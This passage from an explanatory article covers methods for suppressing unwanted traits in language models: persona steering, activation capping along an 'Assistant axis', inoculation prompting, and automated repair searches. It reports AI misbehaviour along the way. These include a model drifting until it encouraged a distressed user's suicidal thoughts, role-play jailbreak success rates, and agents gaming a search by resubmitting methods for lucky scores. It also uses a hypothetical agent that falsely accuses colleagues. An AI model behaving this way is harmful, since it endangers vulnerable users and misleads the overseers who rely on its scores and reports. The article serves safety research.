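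*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on sycophancy and hallucination in three small models. Subtracting the vector from the original models brought the trait's score below 6% in every case. The answers usually stayed coherent, but steering Llama against hallucination at full strength lowered its coherence score to 40%.

Preventative steering kept the answers coherent and changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs. Judged by general ability alone, it looked safe. But Tang and colleagues also measured how often the models gave in to harmful requests. Fine-tuning without steering had pushed the trait scores up to between 89 and 100%, and steering at full strength had these effects:

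| Trait and model | Trait score with steering | Successful attacks without steering | Successful attacks with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

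Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals much more than it changed hallucination. This made the models safer, perhaps because the hallucination examples had weakened the refusals and steering prevented some of that. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which varied between tests. Attacks on Qwen 14B succeeded as often as before, but on another safety test its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

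There is less evidence on whether such a change lasts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early stages of a model's training still steer the finished chat model. A supplier could therefore probably keep using the same vector to monitor a trait through later updates. But because the direction the vector describes persists in the model, later training could also strengthen it again.

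### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a model's whole character instead of a single trait. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. The roles' activations differed mainly by how closely each role resembled the helpful Assistant that chat training produces. The researchers computed the Assistant axis by subtracting the average activations of the other roles from those of the normal Assistant.

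Models moved away from the Assistant end in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, but stayed close to it when helping with code or writing. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To prevent such drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a threshold τ along the axis:

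*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 2 and the activations measure 1.2 along the axis, the minimum is −0.8, so the formula adds 0.8*v* to raise them to 2. If they measure 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. This makes capping more selective than ordinary steering, which changes the activations even when the model is behaving normally.

Lu and colleagues tested capping in two of the models on 1,100 prompts that use role play to get harmful answers. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But they used these same tests to choose the threshold and the layers, so results on new tests may be worse. Between 65% and 89% of the attacks had succeeded without capping, so many still worked with it.

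The method would probably not help much with Priya's agent. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not which role it has taken on. For instance, angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. An agent that politely reports Tom during a spreadsheet job may stay within the normal range.

### Inoculation prompting

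Developers can also keep a trait from spreading by changing the prompts in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals.

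Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training makes smaller corrections. In the training rule for the small network that produced complaints about colleagues, the size of each correction depended on the error. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.05, the error is 0.95. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the error falls to 0.05 and the correction is 19 times smaller.

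The method also works on emergent misalignment. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated broad misalignment in three settings, one of them insecure code. The models still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that was about writing code but didn't mention errors did not have the same effect on broad misalignment.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model towards answers that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. They also report a case of over-inoculation, where asking for a trait too strongly pushed the model towards the opposite trait. An agent over-inoculated against suspicion could become gullible.

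Inoculation's greatest weakness is that it can fail in new situations. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect with other instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt, even instructions with the opposite meaning. Training models on answers they had written themselves, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. An agent inoculated with "You suspect your colleagues without evidence" might therefore become suspicious when Priya's company tells it not to suspect colleagues without evidence.

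*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the activations it produces are closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. Activation similarity predicted this effect better than similarity of wording did, so testers searching for triggers could use it to decide which prompts to try first.

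### Automated repairs

Finding a good repair can take many attempts, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated the search in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each on a small open model for about 30 minutes and sharing their results.

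For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score of 1 a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The combined score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests, which rewards improvement on all of them. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, while closing 100% on one and 0% on the other gives 0%.

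The improvements held up well in new situations. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. In Petri's simulated conversations, which lasted one, three or five turns, the best methods lowered the misbehaviour score for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over.

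The evidence for selectivity is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it lowered the model's score for general knowledge, maths or instruction-following so much that the 95% confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the interval for the old one. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

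In these experiments the agents repaired one failure at a time, and the check covered only the three abilities. In a later, stricter experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse or made the model more likely to suspect it was being tested or to refuse harmless requests. With about 2,400 training examples, the best solution reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

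Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for a repair. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. The result shows that a long search with feedback can beat a single untested idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and it doesn't show that the agents are better researchers.

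A search like this can reward cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly when an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest automated research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. That risk is smaller for failures with good tests, but unjustified suspicion is not one of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

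### Less suspicion, the same resistance to fraud

Priya's supplier would first have to build a test for unjustified suspicion, perhaps by writing pairs of cases that look alike but differ in the evidence. In one case, rows vanish from the sales table and the log contains an order from Tom's manager to delete them. In the other, rows also vanish, but the log shows that Ben has been sending them to a competitor. The agent should accept the explanation in Tom's case and report Ben.

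To find the cause, engineers could delete any hostile notes from the agent's context and tell it that colleagues may have conflicting orders. If the false accusations stop, better instructions may be enough without retraining. If they continue, the engineers can look for unfounded accusations in the training data and for a matching pattern in the activations. They should build a persona vector by comparing unfounded suspicion with a fair judgement of the same evidence, because comparing suspicion with trust would produce a vector that also contains justified wariness.

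Even a good vector might not reduce false accusations without making the agent miss more fraud. Suppose the agent gives every case a suspicion score and accuses someone when the score is above 0.52. Scores for innocent colleagues follow a bell curve with an average of 0, scores for real frauds follow one with an average of 2.17, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The agent then accuses about 30% of innocent colleagues and catches about 95% of frauds. The supplier could lower every score by 1.12, which would cut false accusations to about 5% but also cut the share of frauds caught to about 70%. Increasing the distance between the two averages to 3.29 and adjusting the threshold would cut false accusations to about 5% while still catching about 95% of frauds.

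| | Innocent colleagues accused | Frauds reported |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 30% | 95% |
| Every score lowered by 1.12 | 5% | 70% |
| Averages moved further apart | 5% | 95% |

Lowering every score protects Tom but lets many more frauds through, which is the same trade-off as making the agent more trusting in general. If the score depends on the activations through a fixed direction, subtracting α*v* lowers it by the same amount in every case, so it can't widen the gap between the averages. Capping high scores would be no better, because real frauds score highest. The agent has to learn to distinguish the two kinds of case, so the supplier should train it on both members of each pair.

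Some measurements would then have to improve, while others would have to stay where they were:

| Measurement | Required result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent colleagues accused | Falls from 30% to 5% | The suspicion remains |
| Accusations the agent maintains after someone confirms an innocent explanation | Fall close to zero | The agent still ignores contrary evidence |
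| Real frauds reported | Stay at 95% | The agent has become too trusting |
| Hidden instructions in mail that the agent obeys | Do not rise | Outsiders can manipulate it more easily |
| Harmless requests refused | Do not rise | The agent has become too cautious |
| Accuracy of sales tables | Stays the same | The repair has damaged an ability |
| Runs in which the agent suspects a test | Do not rise | The other results are less reliable |

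Showing that something has stayed the same takes more cases than people might expect. With 200 frauds before the repair and 200 after it, a fall from 95% to 90% would just miss the usual standard for ruling out chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen by no more than two points, the supplier would need about 900 cases before the repair and 900 after it, even if the measured rate did not change.

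To see whether the change holds, testers should run the agent at the end of the quarter and with a hostile note. They should also try new colleagues, tasks that resemble the original bad examples, and instructions that push the agent towards trust or towards suspicion. The supplier then has to repeat the measurements after every update, even one that has nothing to do with colleagues, because training models on insecure code changed much more of their behaviour than the code they wrote.

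If false accusations fall only when missed frauds rise, the repair has made the agent less suspicious without improving its judgement. Priya's company may then be better off keeping the original agent and having someone check the evidence before it sends each accusation.
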